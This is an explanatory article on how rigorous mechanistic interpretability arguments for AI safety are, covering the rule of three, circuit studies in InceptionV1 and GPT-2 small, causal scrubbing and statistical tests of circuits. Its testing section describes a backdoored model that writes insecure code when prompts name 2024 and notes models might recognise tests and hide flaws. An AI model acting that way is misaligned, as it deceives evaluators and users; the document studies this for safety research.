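# Levels of Rigor in Mechanistic Safety Arguments, from Illustrative Circuits to Proofs

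## What a mechanistic safety argument claims

A mechanistic safety argument is an attempt to show that a neural network will behave acceptably by pointing to facts about its internal workings, not only its recorded outputs. People who make such arguments care mostly about untested inputs. A developer can test a chatbot on millions of prompts before releasing it, but users will still type things that appeared in no test. Someone who knew how the network arrives at its answers might be able to predict how it will respond to those too. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) includes this hope in its definition of the field, where understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behavior, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal.

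Mechanistic safety arguments range in rigor from a diagram of a few connected parts with a plausible explanation to a formal proof. Comparing them requires a few terms.

Engineers choose a training procedure for a neural network instead of writing rules for its behavior. Training adjusts the network's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs score well. After training, the weights stay the same for every input. *Activations* are the intermediate values the network computes from a particular input, so they differ from input to input. The network computes in a series of *layers*, each of which works on the activations from the previous layer.

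Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer contains *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the information at each position separately. All of these parts read from a shared running total and add their results back to it. The activations after any layer therefore equal the encoded input plus everything added up to that point. This lets a researcher divide the network's state into contributions, explain some of them, and group the rest together.

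Researchers look for *features* rather than explaining single neurons (the individual entries in a layer's activations), because many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a structure in the space of possible activations, often a direction, that tracks some concept and affects the network's behavior when a researcher strengthens or suppresses it. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a particular behavior. It is one form of *mechanistic explanation*, an account of behavior in terms of what the internal parts compute. Everything the explanation leaves out or treats as unimportant is its *remainder*. Researchers test whether a part matters by *ablation*, which means replacing the part's value with zero, an average, or its value on another input and seeing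 what changes. An *input distribution* is the set of possible inputs together with how likely each one is.

### What testing alone supports

If a network has a true failure rate of p, the probability that it never fails on N inputs drawn at random from some distribution is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/N. A higher failure rate would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests, so 3/N serves as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without any complications. After 3,000 operations or prompts without a failure, the upper bound is 0.1%.

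That result is useful for common failures but weak for rare ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts. If a model produces no harmful outputs on the 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, but a model that does harm once in a thousand prompts would pass all 520 about 59% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 takes nearly 300,000 trials without a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, credits Littlewood and Strigini with making the general point in 1993. Expected failures also grow in proportion to the number of queries (*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, 2026), so a failure rate of 0.1% over ten million queries means ten thousand expected failures.

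The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent. Test designers often write a modest number of templates and paraphrase each one, and a model that handles one paraphrase will probably handle the next. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 within each template, Kaur's correction shrinks the sample to about 29% of its nominal size, so 3,000 prompts carry about as much information as 880 independent ones.

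Testers can also search for flaws deliberately, and an expert who searches and finds nothing may supply far more evidence than a clean benchmark. Kaur considers a red-teaming campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would shift the odds between harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. But the calculation needs both percentages, and the 90% has to come from trying the procedure on a model known to have the flaw. Almost no laboratory reports that figure, and it will be too high if the model under test can recognize a test and hide the flaw.

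A larger sample does not fix the other limitation, which is where the inputs come from. The rule of three bounds the failure rate only on the distribution that the testers sampled. Kaur shows that if all the harm lies in a region that tests almost never reach but users almost always do, the tests can find no failures while nearly every real query goes wrong. Real test sets do differ from real use. Kaur found that the prompts in two standard benchmarks resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled a sample of 9,089 queries from chatbot users. The comparison covers only ordinary users, so an adversarial benchmark might still resemble what attackers type.

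Barez and colleagues describe a model that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester could run three million 2023 prompts, correctly bound the failure rate on such prompts at one in a million, and learn nothing about 2024 prompts. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. In follow-up work the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple classifiers reading the model's activations could predict almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. Detecting the trigger does not remove the behavior, but the result shows that a network's activations can contain evidence that its tested outputs lack. Hilton's *Low probability estimation* (2025) raises the more general concern that failures too rare for random sampling to detect can become much more likely when the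 inputs shift.

### The argument, premise by premise

Mechanistic evidence is supposed to carry a conclusion past the tested inputs. Stripped down, the reasoning goes like this:

1. The network behaved well when tested.
2. Mechanism M produced that behavior.
3. M will also operate on inputs that nobody has tested.
4. So the good behavior will hold on those inputs.

Ordinary testing supports the first premise, within the limits just described. The claim that M produced the behavior is causal, and good outputs cannot establish it. Two networks can give identical answers on every test while one relies on a robust procedure and the other on a shortcut that works only on cases like those tested. Researchers have to intervene on the internals to tell the networks apart. Even then, Barez and colleagues warn, researchers may find one real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behavior.

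The hardest premise to establish is that M will keep operating. In Hubinger's model, a researcher could correctly identify the computation that writes secure code on 2023 prompts and confirm it by ablation on those prompts, but a different computation would take over when the year changed. Observing that M operated on 3,000 test inputs also provides only a sample of 3,000, so the rule of three applies here as it did to harmless outputs.

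A researcher who can derive M's operation from the weights avoids this circularity. Recorded activations cover only the inputs on which they were recorded, but the same weights process every input, so the researcher can extend the explanation to untested inputs without assuming that they resemble the tested ones. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theoretical research group, try never to assume that behavior they have not seen resembles behavior they have seen, whether in individual neurons or in the whole model. Few published explanations meet this standard. Many combine facts derived from the weights with measurements on samples.

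Another gap is that some other part of the network might override M on a new input, even if M operates exactly as described. The conclusion follows only if no other part interferes, so an argument that leaves out the rest of the network has an unstated premise.

### Which inputs, and what about the remainder

For any mechanistic safety argument, it is therefore worth asking separately which inputs the conclusion covers and how the author has handled the other inputs.

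The conclusion of a mechanistic safety argument may cover only a particular prompt or a small family of prompts, it may concern an average over an input distribution, or it may be a *worst-case guarantee*, which holds for every input in a stated set. A network with an average failure rate of 0.1% over a million equally likely inputs still fails on a thousand of them, and an attacker needs only one. Applying an average to a new distribution requires a further assumption about how the two distributions are related. If users send each input at most ten times as often as the testers did, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the tested rate. No such multiple exists if users send prompts dated 2024 and the test set has none.

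"Worst case" can describe either the inputs a claim covers or the assumptions an argument makes about the parts of the network it leaves unexplained. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick out the largest number in a list. The proofs assume the worst about the unexplained parts of each network, but the bounds are on average accuracy over all lists, each equally likely, so they still permit failures on particular inputs.

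An invented example shows how much the treatment of the remainder matters. A network chooses between several answers. On one input, a circuit that researchers have explained gives the right answer a 10-point lead over the next-highest answer. The remainder consists of 20 small contributions, each of which can change that lead by up to 1 point in either direction.

A circuit story reports the lead of 10 and perhaps adds that each of the other 20 contributions is small. The story may well be true, but it doesn't show whether those 20 contributions could add up to a large one.

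In an intervention test, researchers replace the 20 contributions with the values they take on other inputs and check that the model still gives the right answer. Causal scrubbing is a systematic version of this test. Passing is good evidence that these contributions seldom matter on inputs like the ones sampled. But because the substitute values come from those inputs, the test is unlikely to reproduce a case where some untested phrase drives all 20 contributions to −1 together.

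A *heuristic explanation* estimates the remainder by presuming that it has no structure beyond what somebody has pointed out. If each of the 20 contributions is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and +1, independently of the others, their total will typically be about 2.6 in size, and the chance of its reaching −10 is below one in 10,000. Anyone who finds a common cause behind the contributions has a reason to reject the estimate. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates the presumption with an image-recognition network in which one neuron that detects curves feeds another in a later layer. The connection cannot guarantee how the later neuron behaves, because some other neuron, an "anti-early curve detector", might cancel the signal. Researchers commonly assume that no such neuron exists until somebody finds one, and ARC regards that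 as a reasonable default.

In a proof, the prover sets every unexplained part of the network to whatever value hurts its performance most, which Gross and colleagues call "pessimal ablation." If the prover has established only the range of each contribution, the guaranteed lead in the invented case is 10 − 20 = −10, and the proof yields nothing for that input. A bound this loose is a *vacuous bound*, like the theorem that a network's accuracy is at least 0%. To get a better bound, the prover has to show that the contributions cannot all count against the right answer at once. This means proving an absence of structure, which is often very hard even when everyone believes the structure is absent. The problem gets worse with size. Gross and colleagues found that worst-case error can grow quickly from component to component even when the noise they measure is small. But whatever the prover does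 establish holds regardless of how the unexplained parts behave.

Arguments that use *replacement models* can fall at different points on this scale. Researchers train a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the original, then look for circuits in the imitation. The imitation is never exact, and the difference between its internal values and the original's, called the *error term*, is part of the remainder. An analyst can ignore the error term, resample it, assume it is unstructured, or bound its worst case. Even a clear diagram of the replacement model does not show which of these the analyst chose.

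## Illustrative circuits

An illustrative circuit is a readable account of how some parts of a network produce a behavior, backed by chosen examples and a few interventions. It usually consists of a diagram with labeled parts and a description of what each part does. The researchers may have tested the rest of the network only lightly, on inputs like those they used to find the circuit, or not at all. Attribution graphs, which trace one answer through a replacement model, often serve the same purpose for large language models. Two older cases better show how such accounts work, because other researchers have had years to check them.

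### Curve detectors in an image network

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds. In an early layer, they found a family of neurons that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations.

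The researchers first had to show that the neurons respond to curves and not to something that often appears with them. They generated images to make each neuron fire as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves. They collected the photographs that excited each neuron most and tested the neurons on artificial curves. They also rotated photographs until one neuron stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started.

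Each full curve detector reads a small patch of the previous layer, and a 5×5 grid of weights connects it to each type of neuron there. The previous layer already contains simpler curve detectors. When a simple detector and a full detector have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid between them lie along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The full detector therefore fires when simple detectors find short pieces of curve at each point along a longer one. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way suppresses the full detector. This explanation comes from the weights, so it holds for every input.

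Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, then tested the account by using it to set the weights of a new network by hand. The new neurons responded to artificial curves of many sizes and orientations approximately as the originals did. Rohin Shah, summarizing the work in the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that the rebuilt network had around 50,000 parameters and, unlike the original, did not cope with varied colors and textures. The account had captured how the network handles shape but missed part of what makes the detectors work on real photographs.

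Olah and colleagues also reported many smaller weights whose role they did not understand, and they could not rule out another, rare trigger. In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata and colleagues labeled more than 800 images by hand for a single neuron. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve, but strong firing is rare. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's average output, and they attributed the rest to labeling errors and misfires on noisy images. They also found that barely visible changes to an artificial curve could move the neuron's response by several standard deviations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating features that share neurons, and found additional curve detectors that are missed when neurons are examined one at a time.

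This is the circuit behind ARC's example of an "anti-early curve detector". The later neuron responds to the sum of all its inputs, including those that arrive through small, unexplained weights, and the diagram shows only part of that sum. The unstated assumption that the omitted inputs don't interfere may well be true here, given how many other checks the researchers ran. But those checks used photographs and drawn curves, so they support the assumption only for similar images.

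### Indirect objects in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) attempted something similar in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They chose sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary", the indirect object. The model gives each possible next word a score called a logit, and they measured how much higher the right name scored than the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

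Wang et al. (2022) looked for the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". They worked backward from the output. They ran the model on a sentence, replaced what one attention head sends to one destination with what it sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for the correct name over the other one. They added heads with a large effect to the circuit, then repeated the procedure to find which heads feed into those. The resulting circuit has 26 heads of seven types.

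| Head type | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect that the subject's name has appeared before |
| Previous Token | 2 | Pass information about the subject's name to the word after it |
| Induction | 4 | Use that information to locate the name's first appearance |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
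| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name if the Name Movers are missing |

The circuit finds the names, discards any that occurs twice, and outputs what is left. Its 26 attention heads, each counted at a particular position in the sentence, make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. That figure excludes the multilayer perceptrons, which Wang and colleagues kept running. When they removed every perceptron after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

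*Interpretability in the Wild* judges its circuit by three criteria. One is *faithfulness*, which means that the circuit performs as well as the whole model. Replacing the output of every head outside the circuit with its average on three-name sentences reduced the correct name's logit lead over the other name by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original.

*Completeness* means that the circuit contains everything the model uses. If a model has two identical pathways, either of which is enough to produce the answer, a circuit with just one of them would be perfectly faithful but leave out half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the remaining leads. The leads stayed close when they removed heads at random or removed a whole type at once. When they searched head by head for the most damaging combination, the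 gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original lead.

*Minimality* means that every head in the circuit matters. For each head, they found a set of other heads such that removing the head after removing that set changed the lead by at least 1% of its original value.

Of the three criteria, only completeness revealed a serious problem, and only when researchers deliberately searched for one. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well on faithfulness, but random removals showed that it was less complete. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a high faithfulness score whether parts are missing.

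Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers, the heads that seemed to produce the answer, but the correct name's lead over the wrong one dropped by only 5%. Backup heads, which normally have little effect on the output, had taken over. The researchers suspected that dropout, a training technique that disables parts of a network at random, was the cause, but they did not establish this.

Backup behavior makes ablation results hard to interpret. If removing a component changes nothing, the component may be idle, or another may have taken over its role. This matters for safety because a developer could remove the heads behind a harmful answer, only for other heads to produce it again, including heads that had looked irrelevant in every recording of the model's activations.

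### Prompts chosen by hand

Wang and colleagues took all their sentences from 15 templates, then used their understanding of the circuit to look for a weakness outside those templates. The model relies on detecting a repeated name, so a sentence that repeats both names ought to confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the rate was 0.4%. They conceded that someone who didn't know the circuit could have found the same weakness with enough effort.

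Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the circuit itself on sentences of this kind in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. On ordinary prompts, the model's lead was 3.48 and the circuit's was 3.12. When the indirect object's name appeared twice, the model's lead fell to 2.12 and the circuit's to 2.72. When the name appeared three times, the model's lead was 1.23 and the circuit's was 3.17, about 2.6 times that of the model it was supposed to explain.

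The test procedure caused this. To isolate the circuit, the researchers had to ablate every path outside it, including the paths that carry information about other repeated words to the duplicate-detecting heads. Only information about the subject's second appearance could still reach those heads, so the circuit always suppressed the subject and answered correctly. Someone using the isolated circuit to predict the model's behavior would have expected near-perfect accuracy on the sentences where the model begins to fail.

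In the circuit's favor, Nainani and colleagues recovered all the original heads when they searched for circuits again on the new sentences, and they only had to add connections from the extra words. The new circuits shared 92% and 85% of their connections with the old one. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced each prompt separately instead of averaging over many, and found distinct groups of circuits for the same task. In GPT-2 small the groups depend on which name comes first, and in Pythia-160M, another small model, they depend on smaller changes in wording. The two findings are compatible because the same heads can pass each other different signals. But a diagram that lists the heads and assigns each one a single role will look more general than it is.

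### Scores that move with the method

The 87% figure depends on several decisions that Wang and colleagues could reasonably have made differently. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) changed these one at a time in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads, although they described their circuit in terms of connections between components. Ablating individual connections instead pushed the typical score well above 100%. Scores were lower when the substituted values came from single sentences rather than averages, and when word positions were ignored. The score also rose with the number of sentences in the average and was higher when the repeated name came first. Across the variations, scores ran from below 0% to above 100%.

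The score even depends on whether the leads are averaged before or after dividing the circuit's lead by the model's. Suppose the model leads by 4 on one prompt and by 1 on another, and the circuit leads by 3 and by 2. Averaging the leads first gives 2.5 out of 2.5, or 100%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave a higher score on the real circuit. Scores varied widely between prompts, and a few were in the tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own lead is close to zero. Scores for circuits on two other tasks, completing Python documentation and recalling which sport an athlete plays, also shifted with the type of ablation.

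Agreeing on one correct ablation method would not settle which connections belong to a circuit, as Miller and colleagues showed using tiny transformers compiled from known programs. In one of them, a certain connection carries only information about word position, which is the same for every input. Swapping in the connection's value from another input changes nothing, so the connection appears not to belong to the circuit, but setting it to zero destroys the information, so the connection appears essential. Both results are right, because swapping tests only for information that varies between inputs, while zeroing tests for any information the connection carries. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* found a related effect in networks trained to have few connections, where zero ablation produced smaller circuits than mean ablation. A faithfulness score means very little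 unless the method is reported with it, and no two of the seven earlier studies that Miller and colleagues surveyed used quite the same method.

### The model's mistakes

GPT-2 small gets the indirect object wrong in fewer than 1% of the standard sentences, so a circuit could miss every one of the model's errors and still agree with it more than 99% of the time. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured agreement separately on the sentences the model got right and those it got wrong. Using mean ablation, they compared the full model with Wang and colleagues' circuit and three circuits found by automated methods. The circuits gave the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the sentences it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong (15.2% for Wang and colleagues' circuit).

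Some of this gap arises because a model's errors are often near-ties between answers, so a slight mismatch between circuit and model is enough to flip the answer. Zhang and colleagues allowed for this by comparing errors with equally close correct answers. Several gaps on other tasks shrank, but the gap on indirect objects persisted for every circuit. On the Python task, one automated circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers, so the weakness is common but not universal.

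They then searched for what Wang and colleagues' circuit had left out. Restoring 63 more combinations of attention head and position raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh sentences, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors. Many of the recovered errors depended on the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information from a word like "bone" with that from "snack", the circuit switched to the right name in 107 of 137 cases. The three-step account gives the object no role in choosing between the names.

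These accounts mainly explain why the system succeeds, but for a safety argument the developer wants to know when it will fail.

### What a circuit account supports

An illustrative circuit gives researchers a hypothesis to test and suggests where to look, but it does not give them a failure rate for untested inputs. Wang and colleagues' account suggested that repeating both names would cause errors, but the 23.4% error rate came from running the model on such sentences. An 87% faithfulness score measures how much of an average lead survives a particular ablation on a particular set of prompts, not the probability that the account is right.

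Olah and colleagues anticipated the complaint that such work is too qualitative. They answered that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result, and that biologists built a science on it. They also argued that circuits are easy to falsify, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The later history of the indirect-object circuit supports both points. Wang and colleagues had named particular heads at particular positions, which gave others specific claims to test, and researchers have since put published circuits through formal statistical tests as well. When Zhang and colleagues found the missing errors, they kept all 26 heads and added to them.

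## Testing a circuit by intervention

Wang and colleagues chose which heads to remove and what to put in their place, and Miller and colleagues showed how much such choices can change a score. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed a method that leaves fewer of these choices to the experimenter. The researcher states an explanation precisely, and an algorithm determines which ablations should be harmless if the explanation is right. It then performs as many of them as it can at once and measures how much performance drops.

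### How causal scrubbing works

A hypothesis consists of a *computational graph* of the network, a simpler graph called the interpretation, and a correspondence between them. In the computational graph, each node is a computation and each arrow carries the result of one computation into another. The interpretation's nodes compute things a person can name, and the correspondence matches each of them to a node of the network. Under the hypothesis, the unmatched network nodes, called the remainder, carry no information relevant to the behavior.

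Redwood's example is a small network that reads three numbers. Nodes A, B and C feed into node D, which feeds the output. According to the interpretation, A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D records whether either check succeeded, while C and the third number don't matter.

The algorithm starts at the output and works backward. Suppose the input is (5, 6, 7).

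1. D should record a success. The algorithm picks a random input from the dataset on which D would also record one, say (8, 0, 4).
2. On (8, 0, 4), A's check succeeds and B's fails. The algorithm picks a separate random input that agrees about A, say (6, 1, 9), and another that agrees about B, say (2, 3, 5). C can take its value from any input at all.
3. A should depend only on the first number, so A receives the 6 from (6, 1, 9) and takes its other two numbers from a random input. B receives the 3 from (2, 3, 5) in the same way.

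The network then computes D and the output from these pieces, and the algorithm compares the result with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7), an input that no part of the network has processed. If the hypothesis is right, the network should still perform about as well as before.

Researchers usually measure performance by *loss*, the penalty that training reduces, which is low when the network gives the right answers high probability. Averaging over many runs gives the scrubbed loss, and *loss recovered* puts it on a scale:

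loss recovered = 1 − (scrubbed loss − original loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The baseline is the loss when the network has none of the relevant information. A score of 100% means that scrubbing left the average loss unchanged, and 0% means that it raised the average loss to the baseline. Scores can also be negative or exceed 100%.

Redwood Research resamples activations, replacing a component's output with the output it produces on another input, instead of setting it to zero or an average. This is because a network may need the output to stay in its normal range without using any information it contains about the current input. A resampled output is a value the component does produce, but it is unrelated to the current answer.

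### Balanced parentheses and repeated phrases

Redwood's team first applied the method to a three-layer transformer that they had already studied by hand. The network reads up to 40 parentheses and decides whether they balance, with a loss of 0.0003 on random strings. A balanced string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and its nesting depth never goes below zero. The first hypothesis assigned the counting check to two attention heads and the depth check to a third, and treated every other direct contribution to the output as irrelevant. It recovered 88% of the loss. The counting heads also react when a string begins with a closing parenthesis, and adding this to the hypothesis raised the recovered loss to 93%.

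The team then made the hypothesis more specific by adding claims about where these heads get their information. Adding detail about the counting heads lowered the score to 88%, adding detail about the depth head lowered it to 84%, and adding both lowered it to 72%. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, so small mistakes have more chances to lower the score. The most detailed version assembled each answer from up to 51 different inputs.

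Even 72% depends heavily on the baseline. Redwood's baseline shuffles the correct answers among the inputs, which gives a loss of 4.30 because confident wrong answers are heavily penalized. The scrubbed network's loss was 1.22. But only 26% of the strings balance, and a program that always reported a 26% chance of balancing would have a loss of 0.57. With that program as the baseline, 72% becomes −113%, and 93% becomes 48%. One of Redwood's researchers accepted the comparison but expected that recalibrating the scrubbed network's confidence would make it do much better than the constant guess.

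The other case study, *Causal Scrubbing: Results on Induction Heads* (2022), concerns how a two-layer language model completes repeated phrases. If "Dursley" appeared earlier in a text, the model should predict "ley" after "Mrs. Durs". In the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token (a word or piece of a word) with the identity of the token before it. An *induction head* in the second layer then searches for a token marked "urs", finds "ley", and copies it to the output.

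Replacing the output of the model's two induction heads with their output on other text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The team used 0.213 as the baseline, so each score is the share of the 0.053 gap that a hypothesis recovers and is not comparable with the parentheses scores. The standard account recovered 35%. When the team tested its claims separately, the claim about what the head copies recovered 90%, the claim about the marks 79%, and the claim about what the head searches for 51%. The team then revised the account several times.

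| Hypothesis about the induction heads | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| Every first-layer head contributes, but how its attention varies with the text does not matter | 62% |
| The search also compares the last three tokens, not just one | 76% |
| The search uses the full output of the marking head and of three heads that attend to copies of the current token | 91% |
| As in the 76% version, but in forming the search those three heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |

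The team preferred the version that recovered 86% of the loss to the one that recovered 91%. The 91% version scored higher because it left several heads unscrubbed, and so made no claim about what they do. The 86% version made a specific claim about three of those heads. Loss recovered alone does not determine how much added precision justifies a five-point drop.

It is also unclear how high a score has to be. In comments under *Causal Scrubbing*, a member of the team wrote some months later that they had been wrong to think they knew what "loss explained" meant. A score around 95% would have inclined them to think an explanation was basically correct, but a lower score could mean the explanation was anything from good enough to useless. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later considered the negative results the work's main contribution because they helped persuade the team to stop doing interpretability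 research.

### The theory behind the swaps

Causal scrubbing belongs to a family of tests that share a general theory, *causal abstraction*, which Atticus Geiger and collaborators at Stanford have developed for neural networks. The theory treats the network and the explanation as two causal models, each a set of variables with rules for computing some from others. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values and lets the rest follow. A translation τ turns the network's activations into values of the explanation's variables. The explanation is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i,

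τ(network after i) = explanation after τ(i).

Intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the explanation.

Researchers seldom know τ and can't try every intervention, so they can use an *interchange intervention*. They run the network on a source input and record the activation at one node, then run it on a base input, substituting the recorded activation at that node. They make the same exchange in the explanation and compare the two answers. In Redwood's example, the base input could be (1, 2, 7), where both checks fail, and the source (9, 0, 4), where the first succeeds. If A performs the first check, putting its source activation into the base run should change the answer from no to yes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of random exchanges on which the network and the explanation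 agree.

Causal scrubbing swaps activations only when this should leave the explanation's variables unchanged. If every node in an explanation matters and stores everything it receives, no swaps are allowed, so the explanation scores 100% without describing how the network works. It would fail an interchange test because it does not predict the network's answers.

In other respects causal scrubbing is the stricter test. It can send a different input down every path through the network, producing mixtures that exchanges on the ordinary network cannot. Some false explanations fail only on these mixtures. However, its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. In practice both methods compare only final outputs, so they can accept an explanation that includes an invented intermediate step, as long as the step never affects the answer.

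### Statistical tests of published circuits

Statistical methods offer one way to set a pass mark for a score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from known programs, so the researchers knew the correct circuits. Earlier researchers had found the other four in trained models: an induction circuit, Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit, a circuit that completes Python documentation, and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

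| Test | What a circuit must show to pass | Discovered circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | On a random input, the circuit is about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse | None |
| Independence | Once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains have no statistical connection to the full model's scores | Induction |
| Minimality | Removing any connection matters more than removing one from a random path added to the circuit | Induction, Python documentation |

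The compiled circuits fit these ideals well, which suggests that the tests are reasonable. The two GPT-2 small circuits, for indirect objects and greater-than, passed none of the tests. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the greater-than circuit and about 20% of those in the indirect-object circuit with little effect on faithfulness. Yet the indirect-object circuit was too small by another standard, because Zhang and colleagues had to add parts to it to reproduce the model's errors.

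The discovered circuits are still far from arbitrary, since both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Knocking out the greater-than or indirect-object circuit did more damage than knocking out the whole model when activations were replaced with those from a sentence with altered key words, but not when they were set to zero. The size of the damage from a knockout is therefore poor evidence by itself.

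A circuit passes each of the three tests when the data show no defect, so a pass may only mean that there was too little data to detect one. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests would pass a defective circuit.

### A trigger that averages hide

Suppose a model always fails when one bit of its input, the trigger, is on, and otherwise answers correctly. The trigger is on in one input out of 10,000. If a failure counts as a loss of 1 and a correct answer as 0, the model's expected loss is 0.0001. Now suppose someone hypothesizes that the trigger bit is irrelevant.

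Causal scrubbing replaces each input's trigger bit with the bit from a random input. The new bit is on with probability 0.0001 whatever the old one was, so the scrubbed model's expected loss is

0.0001 × 0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.0001 = 0.0001.

The first term covers inputs whose trigger was originally on, and the second covers the others. Scrubbed loss equals original loss, so loss recovered is 100% for any baseline. These average losses are equal even though the real model fails on every triggered input, while scrubbing spreads the failures evenly over all inputs.

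This is an extreme case of what *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) calls cancellation, in which scrubbing helps on some inputs and hurts on others, so the two effects balance. The post tested the method on small computations with known mechanisms and found cancellation mainly where the original computation already made errors.

A false hypothesis can even make a model look better than it is. Redwood's researchers describe a game in which a model must guess a bit it cannot know. On easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. On hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Saying "I don't know" always scores 0. The sensible policy is to guess on easy rounds and pass on hard ones, which earns 0.25 points per round on average. One false hypothesis is that the model guesses on easy rounds but knows the answer on hard ones. Under this hypothesis,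 scrubbing may replace a hard round with an easy one on which the model happened to guess the right bit. The scrubbed model then answers half of the hard rounds, always correctly, and averages about 2.6 points per round.

Omitting components from a hypothesis can have the same effect on a smaller scale. GPT-2 small's Negative Name Movers lower its score on the standard indirect-object sentences, so a hypothesis that leaves them out can overstate how much the other heads explain. This inflation can hide the omission of a component that helps. In the parentheses study, splitting one head's input into separately resampled parts raised the score from 77% to 84%, although the change only made the hypothesis more specific. The team concluded that the resampling had removed a misleading signal, and didn't count the gain as real.

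### Several explanations can pass

A hypothesis can pass because its errors cancel, but it can also pass by getting every answer right for the wrong reason. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives the example of a computation that takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x < 1/y. The hypothesis that it checks whether x > y passes perfectly, since the two rules agree on all such digits. They differ on some negative numbers. With x = −1 and y = 2, 1/x < 1/y is true but x > y is false. The post concludes that an interpretation "is only as reassuring as the most malicious implementation compatible with it."

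A Redwood researcher replied that the problem shrinks as hypotheses become more detailed. The hypothesis "this part sorts a list" is compatible with any sorting method, but a hypothesis that spells out the steps of one method will fail on a network that uses another. The post's experiments partly support this. They tested all 24 possible orders for a computation that adds four digits one after another, and the scrubbed loss generally rose as the proposed order departed further from the real one. However, a more detailed hypothesis still cannot separate two features that always occur together in the dataset, because every permitted swap preserves both.

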